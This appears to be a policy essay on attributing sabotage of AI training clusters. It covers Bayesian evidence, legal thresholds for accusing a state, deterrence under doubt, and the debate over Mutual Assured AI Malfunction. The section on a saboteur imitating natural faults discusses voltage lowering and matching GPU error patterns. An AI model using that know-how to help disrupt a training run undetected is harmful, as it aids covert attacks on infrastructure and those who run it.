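Suppose several faulty GPUs come from the same lot, make the same kind of error and began to fail in the same week. Suppose also that each of these three clues has a 50% probability under sabotage and a 5% probability under natural faults, a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the three ratios gives 1,000, which raises a starting probability of sabotage of 1% to 91%.

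Now suppose that the three clues always appear together. Without sabotage, there is a 5% chance of a bad lot that produces all three, and with sabotage, there is a 50% chance of an attack on the lot that does the same. The combined ratio is therefore 10, the same as for one clue, and the probability of sabotage is 9%.

Most real cases will fall between these two. The right method is to ask how much each clue adds once the earlier ones are known. If the investigator knows that the GPUs came from the same manufacturing lot, a similar error on each of them adds little. Firmware that does not match the official version could add much more, because a manufacturing defect would not explain it.

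Multiplying the probabilities of coincidence is also wrong, even when the pieces of evidence are independent. At de Berk's first trial, a witness testified that the probability of so many deaths occurring during her shifts by chance was one in 342 million. He had multiplied the results of separate tests for three hospitals. By the same method, an innocent nurse who had worked at 20 hospitals and got an ordinary result of 50% at each would end up with a probability of about one in a million.

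The witness's figure also relied on an unrealistic model and biased data. According to Green and colleagues, the correct probability may have been as high as one in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, seven years after her first conviction. An operator who tests several data centres separately could make the same mistake when combining the results.

### When the saboteur imitates natural faults

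A capable saboteur can weaken all of this evidence. If the deliberate faults matched natural ones in number, timing and type, the evidence would be equally probable with or without sabotage. The likelihood ratio would be one, and an investigator who started with a 1% probability of sabotage would still be at 1%.

A saboteur would need detailed knowledge of the chip to imitate hardware faults well. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated a GPU and found that corrupted values tended to recur at regular intervals, such as every 4, 8 or 16 memory positions, because the chip processes data in groups. Single-bit errors were a minority of the bit flips, whereas earlier studies of CPUs reported 72–98%. A saboteur who copied the published CPU pattern would therefore produce the wrong pattern for a GPU.

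The errors also have to be physically consistent. Lei and colleagues added an instruction to report which part of a faulty GPU had calculated each wrong entry, and it was always execution unit 94. To imitate such a fault, a saboteur inserting errors through software would have to place them where a single defective unit would have produced them, even after the work moved to different parts of the chip.

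A mismatch with these patterns is only moderate evidence of sabotage, because the simulation used a simplified kind of defect and real faults vary widely. A saboteur could also avoid much of the difficulty of imitating real faults by lowering a GPU's voltage, since the chip's own circuits would then produce the errors.

A saboteur can more easily imitate the natural fault rate, but doing so limits the damage. Suppose a saboteur adds seven incidents a year to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, about one standard deviation. If each incident sets training back by 35 steps of 20 seconds, the figure used earlier for injected faults, the cluster loses less than an hour and a half of training a year.

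The damage is greater if every incident stops the whole cluster while engineers look for the cause. If each search took a day, the seven deliberate incidents would stop the cluster for a week, or about 2% of the year. But the operator would already lose more than six weeks to the 45 natural incidents, which is a strong reason to speed up the search. With a system that finds the GPU responsible in under an hour, as ByteDance's usually does, the seven deliberate incidents would stop the cluster for less than seven hours in total.

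A saboteur can hide more faults in a larger cluster, but its operator is also under more pressure to resolve each one quickly. With 100,000 GPUs and 450 natural incidents a year, an operator who lost a day to each would never finish a training run. If each incident took an hour, the 21 extra incidents that a saboteur could add within one standard deviation would take up less than a day a year in total.

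Small additions can also become detectable over time. Seven extra incidents a year would add up to 28 after four years, about twice the standard deviation of 13 for that period. This would work only if the natural rate stayed the same, which it may not, because an operator may have replaced most of its GPUs by then.

Imitating ordinary faults therefore protects a saboteur best when the operator diagnoses faults slowly and keeps poor records. A saboteur who wants to seriously delay work on a well-run cluster probably has to take more risk, perhaps by causing a short burst of faults before an important deadline and hoping to be gone when the investigation starts.

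A lack of evidence of tampering does not prove that a skilled saboteur was at work. Suppose natural faults leave no sign of tampering 99% of the time and a perfect saboteur never leaves any. The likelihood ratio for finding no sign is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the probability of sabotage hardly changes. If some saboteurs are careless, the ratio falls below one, and finding no sign makes sabotage slightly less probable.

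### Evidence that does not fit the calculation

Intelligence agencies usually identify an attacker by judgment rather than by multiplying ratios. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as work on three levels. Technical specialists find out how an attack worked, operational analysts combine their findings with other information to explain what the attacker did, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. If someone sabotaged a GPU, specialists might be certain that the person lowered its voltage, analysts fairly confident that the person used a stolen account, and officials unsure which government, if any, gave the order.

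Rid and Buchanan think the range of sources matters more at each step, because computer code rarely reveals a motive. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government and university networks discovered in 1998. Investigators began with digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old aerial photographs of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They could then attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

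Sources like these are valuable for investigating GPU sabotage because they don't depend on the faults. An intercepted order to damage a cluster would be strong evidence of intent even if the errors looked natural. Few companies could obtain such evidence, so an operator with excellent fault records might still need a government's help to identify the culprit.

Other common clues are much weaker. The security company CrowdStrike attributed one hacking campaign to Russia because the attackers had mostly prepared their software during Russian working hours. Rid and Buchanan point out that such patterns are easy to fake, as are language settings and foreign words in the code. A third country could use them to frame someone else. The value of these clues depends on whether the supposed culprit would plausibly have been careless enough to leave them.

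The form of the damage can be a clue to intent. Spies usually avoid causing damage so that they stay unnoticed, whereas saboteurs need to cause some. But Rid and Buchanan note that an intruder can also break something by accident while exploring an unfamiliar system. If an operator finds a rival's software on the computers that control its GPUs, the rival may have disrupted the calculations unintentionally while stealing the AI model. Even evidence that an intruder caused the fault is therefore not enough to prove sabotage.

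Rid and Buchanan call attribution an art and doubt that anyone can reduce it to a calculation. They warn that formal models can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. This is a serious objection to the figures used here. With a likelihood ratio of 20, an investigator who starts with a 0.1% probability of sabotage ends at 2%, while one who starts at 10% ends at 69%. Reporting only the middle figure of 17% would hide how much the result depends on the starting probability.

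The calculation is still useful for checking someone's reasoning. An official who started at 1% and is now 90% sure must believe that the evidence is about 890 times more probable under sabotage than under natural faults. Colleagues can ask which evidence justifies such a high ratio, and whether the official has counted one bad production lot as several separate clues. Rid and Buchanan recommend a similar challenge, in which senior staff look for weak assumptions and, if the stakes are high enough, a separate team repeats the analysis. They leave it to governments to decide when the result is good enough to act on.

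They are also more optimistic than the GPU evidence justifies. They argue that attackers reliably make mistakes and that the perfect cyberattack is as elusive as the perfect crime. But their evidence comes almost entirely from published reports, so, like the known cases of sabotage, it is biased toward attacks that somebody discovered.

Rid and Buchanan also stress that time is a limit, since even the best teams struggle to analyse a well-executed operation quickly. In a crisis, leaders may have to decide before a laboratory has finished examining the GPU, based on little more than an unusual count and a few related clues.

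## When a state should accuse a rival, and what doubt does to deterrence

A government that suspects a rival of corrupting its AI computations can make the mistake of accusing an innocent rival or of staying silent about real sabotage. How sure it needs to be before accusing depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that the rival did it, F the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of missed sabotage. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and silence has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is the better choice if

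p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as missed sabotage, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), so the government should accuse only if it is more than 80% sure. If missed sabotage counts as 1 unit of harm, accusing at 70% would do an expected 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units of harm, while staying silent would do 0.7. At 90%, the figures would be 0.4 and 0.9, so accusing would be better.

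Here p is the probability that this rival was responsible. In the earlier example, the investigator was 90% sure of sabotage but only 68% sure of the culprit, which is below this threshold for an accusation.

A false accusation can damage relations, provoke retaliation and make the next accusation harder to believe. It also leaves the real cause in place, whether that is a bad production lot or a different saboteur. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, recount how American investigators in 1998 first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from, but the intruders were three teenagers in California and Israel.

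Missed sabotage may do less harm than it first seems, because an operator can protect itself without accusing anyone. It can replace the suspect GPUs, reinstall the firmware and restrict access. M should therefore include only the harm that an accusation would have prevented, such as further attacks by a rival that has learned it can get away with them.

A government can also choose a milder or harsher response than a public accusation, and each response has its own threshold. The cost ratios in this table are illustrative.

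| Response | Cost of wrongly using it, compared with wrongly holding back | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the rival's government in private | A quarter | 20% |
| Expelling a few diplomats | The same | 50% |
| Accusing the rival in public | 4 times | 80% |
| Bombing one of its data centres | 99 times | 99% |

At 68% confidence, a government could reasonably ask questions in private while it looked for more evidence. If a laboratory report is due in two weeks, the government can also wait for it, provided the delay would do less harm than the mistake the report might prevent.

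### What "high confidence" means

Leaders rarely receive a single probability. US intelligence agencies rate how likely something is separately from how good the evidence for it is. In their standard vocabulary, "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. An 80% threshold falls on the boundary between "likely" and "very likely".

Confidence levels describe the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, not the likelihood of the event, so an agency could have high confidence that sabotage is unlikely. High confidence generally means analysts have good information and can make a solid judgment, though it can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but lacks enough support from other sources. Low confidence means the information is fragmentary or doubtful.

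Suppose two reports each give an 80% probability that a rival sabotaged a cluster. One is based on altered firmware and an intercepted message, the other on the rival's motive and an unusual number of faults. The threshold formula treats them alike, but the second estimate is more likely to change as evidence arrives, which is a good reason to wait. *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents* (Kastelic, 2022), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, recommends that investigators tell decision-makers how confident they are.

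### What the law requires before a state hits back

A state that only wants to show displeasure can expel diplomats or cancel a visit without proving anything, because these acts, known as retorsion, are lawful anyway. A countermeasure, such as suspending a treaty obligation, would normally be unlawful, and a state may take one only in response to another state's unlawful act.

The victim must show that the act broke an international obligation and that the other state was responsible for it. Kastelic warns against assuming that a state is responsible for every operation launched from its territory. Even if investigators traced a change in GPU voltage to a named person in the rival's capital, they would still need to link that person to the government. States also disagree about whether interfering with computers in another country is unlawful if it causes no physical damage, so the victim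 might identify the responsible government and still have no clear right to take countermeasures.

Countermeasures must not involve force, must be reversible as far as possible and must be in proportion to the original wrong. They may be used to make the other state stop and repair the harm, but not to punish it. They don't have to be of the same kind as the attack, so a state could respond to corrupted computations with a trade measure. If it acts against a state that wasn't responsible, it has broken the law itself.

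A victim of GPU sabotage would find it hard to judge whether a response was proportionate. If it can't tell how many of a year's 45 faults were deliberate, it can't calculate how much harm the saboteur did. Corrupting the rival's training run in return would also be a doubtful countermeasure because the damage would be only partly reversible. The rival could go back to a checkpoint but could not recover the lost time.

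There is no agreed standard of proof for accusing a state of a cyber operation. Kastelic advises governments to use several reliable sources, to give priority to technical evidence and to support their claims even if no law was broken. Giving priority to technical evidence makes sense for most intrusions, where investigators can recover malicious code, but less sense for a brief change to a GPU's voltage.

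Kastelic also recommends talking to all the states involved before taking countermeasures or even retorsion. Talking early is also useful with GPU faults because the accused government may know of an innocent explanation. The false alarm over the Illinois water pump ended once investigators spoke to the contractor whose name was in the log.

### Why a government may stay silent even when it is sure

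Governments often can't safely publish the evidence that would convince other countries. If a government reveals an intercepted order to sabotage a cluster, the rival will learn that someone is reading its messages and change how it sends them. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the right balance* lists the protection of intelligence sources and the victim's relationship with the accused state among the reasons for discretion. Britain's stated policy, as EU Cyber Direct's *Charting of national attribution policies* reports, is to attribute attacks publicly to promote clarity and stability in cyberspace or where it is otherwise in the country's interests. This policy allows the government to stay silent in many cases.

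A state may also avoid accusing a rival because it would be embarrassing. The accusation would reveal that someone got into the country's most important AI cluster, and customers might wonder whether they could trust the models trained there.

A government may also fear that exposure would start a larger conflict. *Secret Wars*, by the political scientist Austin Carson, studies wars in which one power intervened secretly and a rival found out but said nothing. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots fought American pilots for two years, and neither government told the public. A US intelligence review in July 1952 estimated that 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet military personnel were physically involved in the war.

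Carson gives two explanations for this silence. Public knowledge of the Soviet role would have strengthened Americans who wanted a wider war and made it harder for leaders to hold back. Secrecy also let each side show the other that it was willing to fight but wanted to keep the war limited. Carson calls this behaviour collusion, though the two sides had no explicit agreement.

Governments have kept quiet about large losses. Soviet records credit Soviet crews with shooting down 1,097 enemy aircraft in Korea, according to a review in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020). American leaders stayed silent about this direct combat with the Soviet Union, so a government could certainly stay silent about a delayed training run.

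The comparison has limits. Carson's theory fits 12 of the 16 interventions in the book's case studies, but all of these took place in wars, where both sides already feared escalation. Another reviewer in the roundtable notes that records of such operations are often incomplete. Winter-Levy (2019), in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, notes that Carson says little about cyberspace. The same motives could reasonably apply to the sabotage of GPUs in peacetime, but this is an inference.

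A 2016 War on the Rocks article applied Carson's idea to cyberattacks. A victim that publicly denies knowing who attacked it can give in to the attacker's demands without facing pressure to retaliate. Natural GPU faults would make such a denial especially easy, because a government could blame defective hardware and most experts would believe it. The absence of public accusations is therefore weak evidence of what governments privately suspect.

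A state that stays silent also gives up some possible benefits. An account of how an attack worked can help others defend against it. Several governments, including those of Belgium, Britain and the United States, also regard attribution as a deterrent, but Kastelic notes that researchers seriously dispute whether damage to a state's reputation changes its behaviour.

### When a company holds the evidence

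A government deciding whether to accuse a rival may not have the faulty GPU, the firmware or the login records, which in the United States usually belong to the company that runs the cluster. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) observes that state-sponsored attacks regularly hit private infrastructure, and that it is unclear what part companies and governments should each play in attributing them.

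Governments and companies may each hold evidence that the other needs. For example, an intelligence agency may have intercepted a suspicious message but not know that a GPU miscalculated on the same day. Kastelic recommends that governments arrange in advance how to cooperate with companies and set rules for the custody of evidence.

A company's threshold for accusing a rival state can differ from its government's. It may keep quiet to protect its share price or its sales in the rival's country. If it has missed a deadline, it might prefer to blame a foreign saboteur rather than its own engineering. Kastelic advises governments to examine private claims critically before relying on them, and an operator's claim of sabotage would need the same scrutiny.

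Companies and private researchers can also expose an attack, whether or not a government wants to make an accusation. Winter-Levy describes how the research group Bellingcat apparently identified the Russian agents who poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal, and British officials reportedly learned some details only shortly before the public did. SentinelOne, a private company, also exposed sabotage when it published its fast16 analysis. If an AI company published altered firmware with signs of foreign origin, its government would struggle to keep the matter quiet.

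### How doubt weakens deterrence

Doubt about who carried out an attack also affects whether rivals attempt one. Suppose a saboteur expects to gain 10 from corrupting a training run and would lose 40 if the victim retaliated. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 25%. If the victim notices half of all attacks and correctly identifies the attacker in 60% of those, the chance is 30% and the saboteur holds back. If natural faults hide more of the attacks, so that the victim notices only a third, the chance falls to 20% and the attack becomes worthwhile.

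Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of deterrence with several possible attackers and one defender. The defender sees an imperfect signal and decides whether to retaliate against anyone. It can make three kinds of error, which apply easily to GPUs. A false alarm would be mistaking a natural fault for an attack. A detection failure would be mistaking an attack for a natural fault, as Iran did when it suspected faulty parts during the Stuxnet attack. Misidentification means blaming the wrong attacker.

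The model's main result is that one aggressive state makes the others more aggressive. If state A attacks more often, the defender becomes more suspicious of A after every attack and less suspicious of B. B then runs less risk of retaliation and has more reason to attack. Baliga and colleagues see this in the attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses in that attack. North Korea was already a natural suspect because of its earlier attacks.

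Natural faults provide similar cover, although applying the model to GPUs is an inference. When faults are common, a strange error casts less suspicion on any rival, so retaliation becomes less likely and sabotage more attractive. In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence. An operator that quickly diagnoses natural faults should therefore make sabotage riskier for rivals, even if it never finds a saboteur.

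Better attribution doesn't always help. Suppose a defender retaliates only when it is more than 80% sure a rival is responsible. It gets 100 similar alarms, and the rival caused 85 of them. If the defender can't tell them apart, it is 85% sure the rival caused each one, so it retaliates after all 100.

Now suppose a new forensic test shows that the rival certainly caused 40 of the alarms. The rival also caused 45 of the other 60, but the defender can't tell which, so it is only 75% sure about each and does not retaliate. The rival used to face retaliation after all 85 of its attacks, but now faces it after only 40. The defender avoids 15 wrongful retaliations but gives the rival a reason to attack more.

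This example simplifies the model's result that pursuing too much certainty can weaken deterrence. Detecting more attacks can do the same if the attacker in the newly detected cases is hard to identify. Forensic work on GPUs can still be worthwhile, but a government can't assume that each improvement will deter rivals, especially one that shows tampering occurred without showing who did it.

Baliga and colleagues find that a defender does better if it can commit in advance to how it will respond. But it shouldn't promise harsher retaliation after every signal, and may do better to retaliate less after particularly ambiguous ones. For GPUs, a government might announce that it will respond to proven tampering with firmware, but not to an unexplained rise in errors.

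### A proposal to deter AI projects with sabotage

In all these cases the defender wants to prevent sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect states to fear any rival that is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it alone might dominate the others or lose control of it. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would hesitate to start. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

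The proposed sabotage escalates from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and then to wider hostilities. The lower steps include covertly degrading a rival's training runs and using cyberattacks to make its GPUs fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training is often non-deterministic, which gives a saboteur cover. ByteDance has since removed much of that cover by making its production training deterministic.

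They also want every state to know that the others are ready to sabotage a dangerous project, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war. The proposal combines a public threat with some methods that work best if the target doesn't recognize them.

### The critics' case

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective and argue that MAIM doesn't meet them in the same way. One condition is clear attribution: a country under nuclear attack knows whom to strike back at, while advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style or attack through a swarm with no obvious operator. They discuss attacks that use AI, not corrupted GPUs, so applying their argument to hardware faults is an inference. The argument is if anything stronger there, since the victim may not know that an attack took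 place.

The same critics argue that fear of retaliation could deter a state from carrying out the sabotage. They cite a 2018 US policy document under which a sufficiently damaging cyberattack might draw a nuclear response. For covert sabotage, this objection conflicts with the one about attribution. If the United States couldn't tell who had corrupted its GPUs, the saboteur would have less to fear, even if that uncertainty made MAIM as a whole less stable.

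Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the American research organization RAND, doubt that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have reliable enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war. They also fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, creating a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

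The worry about misperception applies to covert corruption, because a state that already suspects its rival is more likely to see a run of GPU faults as the first stage of an attack. The point about hundreds of targets doesn't apply directly, since covert corruption requires access to computers rather than missiles.

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on what states can observe. A state might mistakenly sabotage a rival that is stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or it might miss a new algorithm that needs few chips and fail to act in time. Counting chips and data centres may not reveal how advanced a project is, progress may come too fast for spies to report, and the work may be spread over many laboratories. Spying can also raise tensions, particularly if it looks like an attempt to steal the technology.

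Arnold's argument is about a saboteur judging its target's progress, but we can infer from it that a covert saboteur also has to judge whether its interference worked. If the rival's new model arrives three months late, the cause might be corrupted GPUs, a software bug or a change of plan. A saboteur who can't tell may stop too early or switch to a more dangerous method unnecessarily.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis questions how much sabotage could achieve. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may well notice interference and return to an earlier checkpoint. Sabotage would then delay the project without stopping it, and a delay may not deter a state that thinks it is competing for world domination. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged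 each other covertly, but both kept making progress, only more slowly.

The GPU evidence supports this view of sabotage as a source of delay. By the earlier estimate, a well-run cluster of 10,000 GPUs would lose only hours a year to a saboteur who stayed within the normal variation in faults. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* counts sabotage as significant if it delays American AI development by at least six months. Delaney multiplies a 70% chance that China expects to lose its power, a 60% chance that it acts and a 60% chance that the United States backs down, which gives about a 25% chance that MAIM slows development that much. Those figures are personal judgments and cover everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes. Hidden GPU corruption would contribute very little to a six-month delay unless the victim was very poor at finding faults.

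### Does MAIM need attribution?

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the critics are judging MAIM by the rules of nuclear deterrence, in which a state promises to retaliate after an attack and so has to know who attacked. Under MAIM, a state acts before the rival finishes its project, because it sees the project as a threat. The risk of sabotage can therefore discourage the rival even if no one can attribute a particular act.

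Much of this is right. The saboteur needs to know what its target is building but has no attack to attribute. The target loses the same amount of time no matter who corrupted its GPUs. A government could also reasonably avoid a project it expected someone to sabotage, just as a shipping company might avoid a sea route because of pirates it couldn't name.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that carries on regardless would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. That may be true of shielding a data centre from missiles, but at least some protection against corrupted calculations is cheaper, since ByteDance's sampled checks slowed its training by less than 1%.

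The reply is weaker when sabotage has to influence the target's decisions as well as delay its work. Hendrycks and Khoja define deterrence as shaping how others see risk in order to change their behaviour. They say that if other communication fails, early sabotage can signal that the target has crossed a line. They don't discuss what happens if the target mistakes the sabotage for an ordinary hardware fault, so the argument from here on is inference.

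If the target mistakes sabotage for a hardware fault, it won't recognize the sabotage as a warning. Its engineers will replace the GPU, restart from a checkpoint and continue the project. The saboteur may then think the target has ignored the warning and escalate to an open cyberattack. That attack would surprise the target, which is what gradual escalation was supposed to prevent.

The target can understand sabotage as a warning without proving who was responsible, as long as it recognizes that the failures were deliberate and has some idea of which activity provoked them. Knowing who was responsible becomes important if the target wants to negotiate. A government that suspects either of two rivals doesn't know whose demands to meet or whose promise would end the sabotage.

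The best defence of MAIM here is that states can make the threat in public while keeping each act secret. If everyone knows that rivals sabotage projects that pass a certain point, a target will suspect sabotage when its GPUs start to fail. But it will also suspect sabotage when the faults are natural. A public threat could easily raise a government's starting probability of sabotage from 1% to 10%. In the earlier example, that increase was enough to make sabotage more likely than a natural cause on the same evidence, so a bad production lot could look like a probable attack.

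A large cluster would give a suspicious government many occasions to mistake a fault for sabotage, since some natural faults will coincide with a diplomatic dispute or an important stage of training. The government might then retaliate against a rival that had done nothing. The rival would see an unprovoked attack and might respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this by arguing that poor information and fear of sudden breakthroughs would raise the risk of conflict in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. States would suspect one another anyway, but a doctrine that openly lists GPU failures among its methods gives them a specific reason to suspect that ordinary faults are sabotage. The talks and inspections that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend could reduce the danger, especially if states also shared records of natural faults.

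The doubt also lets a rival claim sabotage it never carried out. Delaney suggests that China could say it had planted malicious code in American training runs, which might stop the United States from trusting its own models. The same trick could work with hardware, because a company with dozens of unexplained faults would have trouble disproving the claim.

A saboteur who wanted the target to know about the sabotage could send it a private message, as War on the Rocks suggests attackers sometimes do. The saboteur could show that the claim was real by naming the hour of the next fault. On 10,000 GPUs with an incident about every eight days, a natural fault would fall in a given hour only about 0.5% of the time, and two correct predictions in a row would happen by luck about once in 37,000 attempts. But it is hard to send such a clear warning and keep the sabotage covert. The target's engineers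 would be watching during that hour and might find out how the saboteur got in, and the target would have someone to retaliate against.

Open sabotage avoids this problem because no state would mistake a missile strike for a hardware fault. Doubts about attribution therefore mainly weaken MAIM's lower steps, which states are most likely to use because they carry the least risk of war.

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects and that each make its own more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja would rather states avoid protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Governments may not entirely control how resilient projects are to GPU faults. Companies are already installing systems that find bad GPUs quickly, because natural faults waste their money. The same systems make covert corruption less effective,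 so a state that still wanted to slow a rival's project might turn to methods that are easier to recognize and more likely to start a war.
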